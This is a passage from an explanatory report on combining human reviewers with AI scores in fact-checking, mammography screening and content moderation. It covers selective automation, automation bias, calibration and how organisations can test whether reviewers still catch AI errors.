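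People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's score was 1 than when it was 0.5, but the researchers estimate that the lost effort had only a small effect on accuracy. Overconfidence was a bigger reason that people did worse than the AI on confident scores. For example, 29% of the statements that people rated as certainly false were true. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, whereas correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1 points.

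The radiologists in the X-ray experiment, by contrast, mainly gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice. Two experiments on such different tasks can't establish this difference.

### Five arrangements compared

In September 2024, another 2,000 people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. When people got no individual scores, they learned only what share of the statements they were judging was true.

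| | Predicted accuracy | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective automation, people see scores | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Selective automation, people see no scores | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything, with scores | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with three levels of score | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, without scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | – |

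The 73.5% is the result of the first experiment rather than a true prediction. All the second-stage results were within 1.6 points of the figures in the first column. The largest miss was for people without scores, who did better than expected, probably because statements the AI is confident about are also easier for people. This violates the assumption that only the stated probability matters.

Selective automation did better than either people with scores or the AI alone, and both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But showing people the scores for the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Those scores were all between 0.33 and 0.69, so they were of little use. Scores helped much more when people decided every case, because people then also saw the confident scores.

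Dell'Acqua's theory implies that a more accurate AI can make reviewers careless. People in this experiment did put in less effort, but they lost so little accuracy that blurring confident scores to keep them alert would not help. The researchers estimate that exaggerating the scores to make people follow them more would raise accuracy at first, from 73.5% with unexaggerated scores to 74.7%, but that accuracy would fall to 73.3% once people learned to discount the exaggeration.

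The time savings were much larger than the gains in accuracy. People who judged every statement with scores spent about 45 seconds on each. Selective automation cut the average across all statements, including the automated ones, to 20 seconds with scores and 16 without. With scores, it takes about five and a half hours of human work per 1,000 statements and produces about 16 fewer errors than the AI alone, or roughly 21 minutes of work per error prevented. That time would be worth spending on a newspaper's front page but not on a trivia website.

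Selective automation also gives reviewers more reason to pay attention. The AI alone would have been wrong on 31% to 50% of the statements sent to people. These reviewers constantly see difficult cases, unlike a caseworker who checks a thousand claims to find one mistake.

To combine people's judgments with the AI's, the researchers fitted a statistical formula that used the AI's score and the probability each person reported after seeing it. The formula reached 75.3%, hardly more than selective automation alone.

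### How much people add to a better model

In an August 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers estimated the results they would get with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026 that could search the web. They combined Sol's scores for 5,000 of the statements with the V(x) they had measured in 2024, without running a new experiment with people. They also recalculated the GPT-4o figures for the same statements.

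| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with scores | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation, people see scores | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, having people decide everything would lower accuracy by more than three points. Selective automation would still send about one statement in seven to people, but raise accuracy by less than half a point. Most of those statements have scores near 0.33 or 0.69, where people are barely better than the AI.

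Even this small gain may be an overestimate. In 2024, people could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which probably explains part of people's advantage. Sol has already searched the web, so the statements on which it still has low confidence may be ones that a search cannot easily settle. Sol is probably also more accurate than the table suggests. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the dataset's answers were wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that sample is typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%.

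In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. They assume people treat the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence even when the two overlap, as the radiologists did with X-rays. The best arrangement then depends on the amount of overlap.

If there is little overlap, people do better with the AI's advice until the AI becomes good enough to decide alone. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, so an office should withhold its advice until it improves. With a large overlap, showing the advice is never the best choice, and the office should switch directly from people deciding alone to the AI deciding alone. In all three situations, automation eventually becomes the best choice if the AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. Training people to recognise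 shared evidence could therefore delay that point.

Amin and colleagues also point out that the assumption behind V(x) usually fails when people and the AI share evidence. In the extreme case where both have exactly the same information, people shown a score of 0.5 would be guessing. But if the software told them only that half of a batch was true, and the batch consisted of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods, they would get everything right, even though the stated probability is also 50%.

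In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided judgments correlated only weakly with the AI's scores (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones), which may be why the predictions were so accurate. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray share much more evidence, so the predictions may be less accurate for them. A hospital could still use V(x) to choose a promising arrangement, but it should test that arrangement before relying on the predicted accuracy.

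### When the software withholds its answer

Researchers often estimate the benefit of selective automation by simulation, using people's unaided answers for the cases the AI declines to answer. This assumes that people who know the AI has declined behave as they would without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in the United States.

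The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. The AI gave a separate score for each cause. One group saw every score. For the other group, the software hid scores that were likely to do harm and displayed a message that "the model defers to you".

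On decisions where the AI was likely to do harm, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its scores. Hiding the scores recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With the scores hidden, clinicians were also more likely to withhold needed treatment than they had been without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreating this condition may be more harmful than overtreating it.

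A real system would probably do worse at choosing which scores to hide. The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong score, and only about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. The remaining harm must have come from something other than wrong scores. Clinicians may have taken a missing pneumonia score as a sign that pneumonia was unlikely. They could still see the AI's scores for the other causes, and a high score for heart failure may have seemed to explain the symptoms. Since the cases without AI always came first, fatigue could also have contributed.

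The fact-checkers, by contrast, judged uncertain statements about as well without scores as with them. They knew what share of those statements was true, and each statement needed only one answer, so no second score could mislead them. An office that withholds scores should probably tell reviewers why they received a case and how often such cases turn out to be problems.

### What the cut-offs take for granted

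The rule for automation works only if statements that score 0.95 are true 95% of the time. The researchers calibrated GPT-4o by sorting statements into 200 bands according to its raw score and counting how many in each band were true. To do the same, an office would need many past cases with known answers.

Scores can also be right on average but wrong for one kind of case. Suppose the benefit office's model gives 1,000 claims a 95% chance of being valid. Of these, 900 depend on the claimant's income, and 98% of those are valid. The other 100 depend on who lives in the household, and only 68% of those are valid. The scores look calibrated because 950 of the 1,000 claims are valid, but if the office approved them all automatically, it would pay 32 invalid household claims. A caseworker might have caught most of those by phoning the landlord.

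*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns that a model can be confidently wrong, so its uncertainty cannot reveal every failure. In one of its tasks, the most accurate method was a rule that chose between the AI's answer and the person's based on the gap between the AI's two most likely answers. This result is encouraging for selective automation, but the researchers applied the rule to responses they had already collected, so they did not test how people would behave under it.

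The formula max(x, 1 − x) also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose wrongly holding up a valid claim does five times as much harm as paying an invalid one, and a claim has a 75% chance of being invalid. If the AI labels all such claims "query", it is right 75% of the time. A caseworker who wrongly queries 10% of the valid claims and pays 30% of the invalid ones is also right 75% of the time, so the rule rates them equally even though the caseworker's errors do less harm.

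Their costs are very different. If paying an invalid claim costs 1 and holding up a valid one costs 5, the expected costs per claim are:

- AI labels the claim "query": 0.25 × 5 = 1.25
- AI labels the claim "pay": 0.75 × 1 = 0.75
- Caseworker decides: (0.25 × 10% × 5) + (0.75 × 30% × 1) = 0.35

The office should send these claims to the caseworker. If it had to automate them, it should pay them, even though three in four are invalid. (All these figures are invented.) Agarwal and colleagues' method can handle unequal costs if the office measures the cost of people's errors at each score instead of how accurate people are.

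Cut-offs can go out of date as well. If employers change the format of their payslips, a score of 0.95 may come to mean a probability of 80%. The researchers note that an office can recalibrate its scores when cases change slowly, but this requires new cases with known answers. An office that never checks its automated claims will have no such cases from that group, and nobody would notice a problem there. It could get them by sending a small random sample of automated claims to caseworkers. People's reliance on the system can change too. V(x) comes from sessions that typically lasted 44 minutes, and someone who has used the same system for a year may rely on it quite differently.

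Finally, nobody wrote the statements in the experiment to fool GPT-4o, but people who commit benefit fraud have a strong incentive to find out which claims the office pays without a human check and make theirs look the same. Suppose the software automatically pays 1,000 claims a month, of which 20 are fraudulent. If 50 more fraudulent claims arrive that resemble the safe ones, the fraud rate rises from 2% to nearly 7%, with no change in the scores. People who post banned content online have a similar incentive. Human checks on a random sample would help here too, because nobody could be sure of avoiding them.

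### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Breast screening is an extreme example of a task where one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Most women whom software places in the riskiest 1% turn out not to have cancer, so a rule that treated a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad would usually send them home. Screening programmes have instead used AI to decide how many people look at each mammogram.

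Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest.

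The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For mammograms with a score of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to read the image before turning on the marks.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

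| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI took 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that it also reduced later diagnoses by 12%. This is the observed difference in interval cancers, and its confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. The result is good evidence that screening with AI is not much worse on this measure, but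 not that it is better.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of it comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the number of interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers stay the same. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

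Some of those cancers might never have caused symptoms. Fifty-three were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. Earlier detection therefore plausibly explains much of the increase, and later screening rounds should show whether these women would otherwise have developed more advanced cancers.

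### Better results from readers who can still be misled

As in the flight simulator, gains on most cases can outweigh losses where the AI fails, so these results can be consistent with the experiment in which experienced readers overlooked many cancers that the AI had missed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues gave a breakdown of the cancers found among roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

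| AI risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software put 85% of the cancers that radiologists found into the 7% of mammograms that two people read. If low scores had made radiologists careless enough to miss half of the cancers in mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, they would have missed six out of 12. At that stage, radiologists had detected 41 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, so even such a severe bias could have gone unnoticed in the total.

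The number of cancers missed at low scores could be larger than this example suggests. In earlier studies of the same software, mammograms with a score of 10 included 87–90% of cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. So more than half of the interval cancers came from mammograms that only one radiologist would read under MASAI's rule. Counting the trial's interval cancers by risk score would show more clearly whether low scores led readers to miss cancers.

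The trial's designers, Lång and colleagues, wanted the scores to influence radiologists and planned "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected the low-prevalence effect to help radiologists recall fewer healthy women when scores were low and miss fewer cancers when scores were high.

The radiologists often did not follow the software. They were told to recall the women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. In the earlier analysis, 72% of the women they recalled from that group had cancer.

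Lång and colleagues take the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that the AI did not introduce a harmful automation bias. That rate is reasonable evidence about commission errors but weak evidence about omission errors, because a radiologist who misses a cancer does not raise a false alarm. The interval cancers are better evidence about omissions, and they suggest that any extra misses were at least roughly offset by cancers that radiologists found with the AI but would have missed without it.

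### What MASAI cannot separate

Unlike the control group, the AI group had one reader instead of two for most mammograms, and its readers knew the risk scores and could see marks on the riskier images. No group had triage with hidden scores, or marks without triage, so the trial cannot show which part of the procedure helped or whether any part did harm.

Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI in ways that differed from MASAI's increased cancer detection by only 4–5%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did not see the AI's results while reading, and that high-scoring cases went to a meeting for discussion. Showing radiologists the AI's findings earlier may explain MASAI's larger gain, but the studies also used different software.

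The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to work on. A difference in skill therefore can't explain the result. But if working with AI had made them less careful when reading without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and the AI would have looked better than it was. There is little sign of this, since they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, about the same rate as in the programme before the trial.

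The effect of AI may also change over time. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software and perhaps came to trust it more, although chance could explain some of the change. Lång and colleagues warn that overreliance could grow if AI proves safe and people get used to it.

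MASAI took place in one country, with one brand of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Observational studies elsewhere also suggest that AI increases detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same share of women. The women were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could explain some of that gain.

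The trial also leaves open whether software could clear the lowest-risk women without any radiologist. In the earlier analysis, radiologists read 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers. At the 50 mammograms an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer found, compared with about eight in the control group. A programme short of radiologists might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere. But some women come to screening with a lump they have noticed themselves, and someone would still need to follow that up when the software detected nothing on the image.

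## Human review of AI decisions in content moderation

Social media platforms also use scores to decide which cases people review, but they handle far more cases than a screening programme and leave many decisions to software alone. In June 2026, Meta said that AI did half of its content review and would do more by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*).

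### From posting to appeal

In a hypothetical example, a woman posts on a social network that a stranger on the bus insulted her religion, and she quotes the insult. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, gives her post a score for hate speech. If the score is very high, the platform removes the post automatically. If it is very low, the post stays up and nobody checks it unless another user reports it.

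Posts with scores too low for automatic removal but too high to be left up without review go into a queue, which the platform ranks by how harmful the posts seem and how many people they may reach. A moderator opens the post, sees the AI's label and decides whether to keep the post or remove it. If the moderator removes it, the person who posted it can appeal to the platform. In the European Union, that person can then take the dispute to an independent body.

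Review workflows vary between platforms. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) describes the one at OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers such as AOL. OpenWeb's AI either publishes a comment and sends it to a paid moderator to check, or holds it until a moderator approves it. A person makes the final decision in both cases, but the AI's choice takes effect first. If moderators fall behind, wrongly published comments stay online and wrongly held ones stay hidden.

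### How the job differs from diagnosis

No test can show whether a post is hate speech in the way a biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right about a shadow. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). The labelers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

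Moderators disagree with one another too. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators judged old comments from large Reddit forums. About a quarter of their answers differed from the forum's original decision. An override may therefore reflect a different reading of the rule rather than a mistake by the AI.

Content moderation usually applies rules that the platform wrote. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforced platforms' own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission.

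Moderators also have little time. Tonneau and colleagues cite a figure of 600 to 800 items per person per day, which leaves 36 to 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Radiologists who screen mammograms can be just as quick, but they look for one disease in a standard image, while a moderator may have to recognise a joke, a slang term or a quotation.

Much of the material is distressing, which gives moderators a reason to look away quickly. A volunteer told Koshy and colleagues that moderators need to clear their queue with as little harm to themselves as possible. *HateBuffer* (2025) proposes modifying hateful text before moderators read it, to protect them. That could make the work more bearable, but softened wording gives moderators less evidence of how bad the original was.

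Agreeing with the AI probably carries little risk for the moderator. A moderator who confirms a wrong removal may never hear about it, because the user may not appeal or a different reviewer may handle the appeal. But if the moderator overrides a correct removal and leaves a violent threat online, others can see the mistake.

### AI suggestions in disputes between unequal parties

These conditions should encourage automation bias, but there is little direct evidence on professional moderators. The experiment on illegal posts by Sekwenz and colleagues tested people who report content rather than moderators. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Agostina Calabrese and colleagues that found structured explanations made moderators faster, but speed does not show whether they caught the AI's mistakes.

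In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested how suggestions affect moderation decisions, although their 50 participants were ordinary platform users. They used 100 real disputes from Dianping, a Chinese review site, each with a customer's complaint and the merchant's reply. Participants chose whom to support on a five-point scale. The researchers treated the merchant as the more powerful party because merchants usually have more information and know the platform's rules better.

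The researchers made altered versions of each dispute by adding one cue, such as a threat or a mention of a platform rule, without changing the core facts. Each participant judged 70 disputes, some original and some altered. Half the participants worked alone, and the other half saw a suggested verdict with reasons, which they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, using the verdicts and reasons of people who had voted on the disputes on Dianping.

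Without suggestions, five of the ten cues moved people towards the merchant. Some did so whichever side used them, so a customer who threatened to complain lost support. The table shows the size of each significant shift. (Each figure is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, so a larger number means a stronger and more consistent effect.)

| Cue added to the dispute | No suggestion | With suggestion |
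| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Offer of compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Longer statement | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Technical language | 0.24 | Not significant |
| Mention of a rule | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Web link with no content | Not significant | 0.31 |

Li and colleagues conclude that AI assistance reduces most of these biases but amplifies a few. The reduction is clear for threats, where people who saw suggestions supported the customer significantly more often than those who did not. The effects hardly changed for compensation and longer statements.

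Anchoring could explain the reduction. The suggested verdict was the same for the original and altered versions of a dispute, so it would have pulled people towards the same answer with or without the cue. A wrong verdict might have made their answers just as consistent. The experiment cannot test this, because the researchers based every suggestion on the majority's verdict and never deliberately suggested a wrong one.

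The two biases that grew are more worrying. Some participants seem to have assumed that the AI had checked the claims. One found links more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although nobody had verified anything and the links led nowhere. A moderator who assumes this may not check claims that the software hasn't checked either.

When a verdict came with reasons for rejecting one side's case, those reasons made people more likely to side with the customer. Reasons for supporting a side had no significant effect.

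Li and colleagues also cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments as evidence that moderators over-rely on algorithmic suggestions. Those experiments studied public-sector decisions, did not test content moderators, and found no extra deference to algorithms.

### Three verdicts on the same comments

Barnoy's study, published in July 2026, compares decisions by OpenWeb's AI, its paid moderators and 863 registered users on ten real comments from AOL. There were two comments in each of five categories: violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and doxxing (publishing someone's private information). The AI and the moderators had already dealt with the comments when OpenWeb asked the users whether each one should stay up.

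The AI had published seven of the ten comments, and the moderators approved five. The moderators agreed with the AI on six. Of the other four, the moderators blocked three that the AI had published and approved one that it had held. Both hate speech comments were among these four.

Barnoy does not report whether the moderators saw the AI's verdict. They decided after the AI had routed the comments, so they may have known which ones were already online. The six agreements could therefore reflect independent judgment or deference to the AI, and the four disagreements show only that the moderators did not always follow it. The users saw neither the AI's verdict nor the moderators'.

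They also don't show that the AI was wrong four times, because "publish and check" is a provisional decision and blocking a comment at the second step was part of the moderators' job. The study includes only comments that a moderator reviewed, so its results don't cover any that software handled alone.

Users wanted to keep 66% of the comments. Their choices matched the AI's 65% of the time and the moderators' 54%. Much of that gap comes from the AI and the users both being lenient. People who kept 66% of comments at random would match the AI about 56% of the time and the moderators 50%. There were only ten comments, so the remaining difference could easily depend on which ones OpenWeb and Barnoy chose.

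### What a fixed number of moderators can prevent

Even moderators who never made a mistake could read only a small share of what people post. Tonneau and colleagues measured the consequences in a sample of tweets from a single day in September 2022. About 0.29% were hateful, and 80% of those were still online five months later.

Software could not have reliably removed the hateful tweets by itself. Classifiers either missed much of the hate or flagged many harmless tweets, often because they confused hate with ordinary rudeness or with quotations like the one in the bus example. GPT-5.1, a language model released after the tweets were posted, found most of the hate but also flagged many harmless tweets. Older classifiers were still useful for ranking tweets, since about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2% of scores.

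The researchers simulated moderators working through such a ranking. Each moderator judged 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators judged each tweet, so every moderator added about 267 reviewed tweets a day. The simulation put tweets in order by this formula:

priority = hate score × log(1 + engagement)

Engagement is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The table applies the formula to four invented tweets.

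| Hate score | Engagement | Priority | Place in queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 20 | 1.83 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1.61 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Ranking by reach makes sense because the 11% of hateful tweets with the most engagement received 80% of all engagement with hate. A team that could remove only 11% of hateful tweets would prevent about 11% of the exposure if it picked them at random, but 80% if it picked the most popular ones.

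In practice, a team doesn't know in advance which tweets are hateful. With the number of moderators that Twitter reported, the simulated system prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets across six languages. It did fairly well in English, French and German, but prevented almost no exposure in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

The researchers also estimated the yearly cost of two more ambitious goals. The dollar figures below for English and for all languages are converted from the researchers' estimates, which were percentages of Twitter's 2021 revenue.

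| | Prevent 80% of exposure | Review 80% of hateful tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | $66 million | $417 million |
| German | $21 million | $14 million |
| All eight languages | $401 million | $843 million |

Preventing exposure takes much less review work overall, though not in German. It takes less because reviewers leave many hateful tweets unread. Two-thirds had no engagement in their first ten minutes, so the formula gives them a priority of zero and puts them last, however hateful they are. Some may spread later, after the platform has set their place in the queue, and a threat that nobody likes or shares can still reach the person it names.

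The simulation also assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they review. If they recognised only 70% of them, the 24.5% would fall to about 17%. Hiring more people would then achieve less than the simulation predicts, especially if they tended to accept low scores without reading closely. A model that ranked tweets better would raise the figure, because the same moderators would find more hate in the tweets they read.

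### Sending likely disagreements to a panel

Several moderators would usually decide more consistently than one, but few teams have time to review every post together. Koshy and colleagues therefore built Venire, a system for Reddit's volunteer moderators that is designed to predict when a second opinion would help.

Venire's model learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to vote, then predicts how the whole team would vote on a new post. If it predicts disagreement, Venire recommends a panel. Panel members cannot see one another's votes until they have cast their own.

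The researchers simulated several ways of choosing which comments to send to a panel, using comments that several people had already labelled. A second person reviewed each chosen comment, and a third broke any tie. The best method compared the first moderator's decision with the predicted majority decision and sent the comments with the largest mismatches to a panel. On a large set of comments labelled for toxicity, using panels for just over 30% of cases made decisions almost as consistent as using them for every case. On a more realistic task, with a real forum rule and less training data, panels had to review about 60% of cases to achieve this.

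Sending panels the posts most likely to split the team did not improve consistency. Suppose 55% of a team would remove a post. One moderator then reaches the majority's verdict 55% of the time and a panel of three about 57% of the time, so the two extra reviews add very little. But if 80% would remove a post and the first moderator keeps it, two more moderators will correct that decision 64% of the time. Panels on divisive posts did reveal more disagreements, which could help a team clarify its rules.

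However, consistent decisions can still be wrong. If most of a team misreads a kind of joke, the model will learn to predict the misreading and will not flag such jokes for a panel. The face-matching design that showed an AI's answer only when it contradicted the person's had the same weakness.

Six volunteer moderators tried Venire on real posts while thinking aloud. Most said that the predictions affected whether they started a panel, and four treated a prediction that matched their own view as a reason not to start one. One said that when they were unsure and the model was confident, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts". The model was correct on about 75% of those posts. Two of the six chose to try to decide before looking at the prediction.

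### What platforms disclose about reviews and reversals

Platforms are meanwhile reducing the number of people who could do this work. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok is replacing moderators with AI. Meta employees told the Guardian that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

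According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta replied that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more violations. This compares AI with people, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes a human reviewer would catch. An average can also hide poor results in some languages, and Meta's employees said that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English.

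Appeals provide some evidence of mistakes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that since the EU law took effect, platforms have reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal appeals, or nearly 50 million. This 30% is not the error rate of AI moderation, because users probably appeal the decisions they think are wrong, and the total does not separate decisions made by software from decisions made by people. Appeals also provide little evidence about harmful posts that moderation missed.

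A reversal rate is even less informative if software also decides the appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI. A second model could correct some mistakes, but one prone to the same mistakes would uphold them, and the platform would count those appeals as confirmation that it was right. EU law requires platforms to involve qualified staff in appeals.

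Independent bodies can check a platform's decision only if they can see the content it judged. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about platforms including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, reports that in the vast majority of account suspensions the platforms cannot or will not provide the content. More than three-quarters of the decisions in its first report went against the platform, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. That share includes cases the user won because the platform sent nothing, so it does not measure how often a person who saw the post would have disagreed with the original decision.

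## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

To measure how many of the AI's errors a reviewer catches, an organisation needs cases where it knows the right answer. It can plant such cases in the queue, or have someone independently work out the right answer for a random sample of real ones. Reversed appeals and agreement rates don't provide this measure. Logs of reviewers' behaviour are easier to collect and can show when a proper test is due.

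### Fake weapons in real bags

Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. It typically does this to 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the X-ray again without the fake. If not, staff inspect the bag. A screener's score is the share of fakes detected. European Union rules require extra training for anyone who scores below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the score.

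*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined how informative these scores are, using 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

Some fakes are much easier to spot than others, so a score based on only a few depends heavily on luck. The researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as screeners on average detected fewer than 90% of them. That is enough for comparing groups, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a test with k times as many fakes:

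new reliability = (k × old reliability) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Starting from 0.7, doubling the number of fakes raises reliability to 0.82, and quadrupling it raises reliability to 0.90.

Chance is most likely to change a test's result when the reviewer's true catch rate is near the pass mark. Suppose the benefit office retrains any caseworker who catches fewer than 75 of 100 planted errors. A caseworker who catches 80% of errors in the long run would still fail about 9% of the time.

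Scores can also become less informative as they improve. Over the four years, the airport's average score rose and screeners' scores became more alike, so the number of fakes needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding weapons or had come to recognise the fakes. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures, with every weapon shown from four angles, and the airport replaced as little as a tenth of the pictures a year. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest fakes when the average score nears 90%.

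*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) shows that easy fakes can be a poor measure of individual screeners. Among 333 screeners of cabin bags, who detected nearly all the fakes, scores from odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months. Among 74 screeners of checked luggage, who saw harder fakes, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The harder fakes were also pictures of whole packed bags, so their difficulty did not depend on which passenger's bag the software chose.

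Half of the planted checked bags were harmless, so the researchers could also count false alarms. If a score counts only detected weapons, screeners who raise alarms readily do well on it. In the cabin study, screeners' alarm rates on bags without a fake ranged from 0% to 19%.

Screeners' scores on fakes are useful evidence only if they predict how well screeners detect real weapons. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, people working for the airport regularly tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners, who caught 79% of those in the analysis. The odds of catching a real item were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation higher a screener scored on the fakes. But screeners detected a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, perhaps because some fakes look artificial. The scores can therefore show who is better at finding weapons, but a screener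 who finds 90% of the fakes will not necessarily find 90% of real weapons.

### Planting errors by the AI

The machines at that airport had no automatic detection of explosives, so the scores measure how well people search unaided. To test how well caseworkers review AI outputs, the benefit office would have to plant wrong ones. It could take old claims that investigators have settled, change the names and dates, and attach a wrong AI label to each. It would also need to stop the planted claims before they triggered a payment or a letter.

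The table shows invented results for one caseworker.

| Planted claims | Number | Overridden | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent, labelled "pay" | 50 | 15 | 30% of errors caught |
| Valid, labelled "query" | 50 | 45 | 90% of errors caught |
| Correctly labelled | 100 | 3 | 3% wrongly overridden |

The caseworker catches 60% of the planted errors overall, but that average hides a poor catch rate for fraud that the AI missed. The 1999 flight experiment avoided this problem by planting six missing alerts and six wrong recommendations and counting each type separately.

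The 3% is only a rough figure, because 100 correctly labelled claims are too few to measure such a low rate. The office would need more than 2,000 such claims per caseworker to reliably distinguish one who wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs from one who overrides 2%, so it could probably measure this error only for the whole team.

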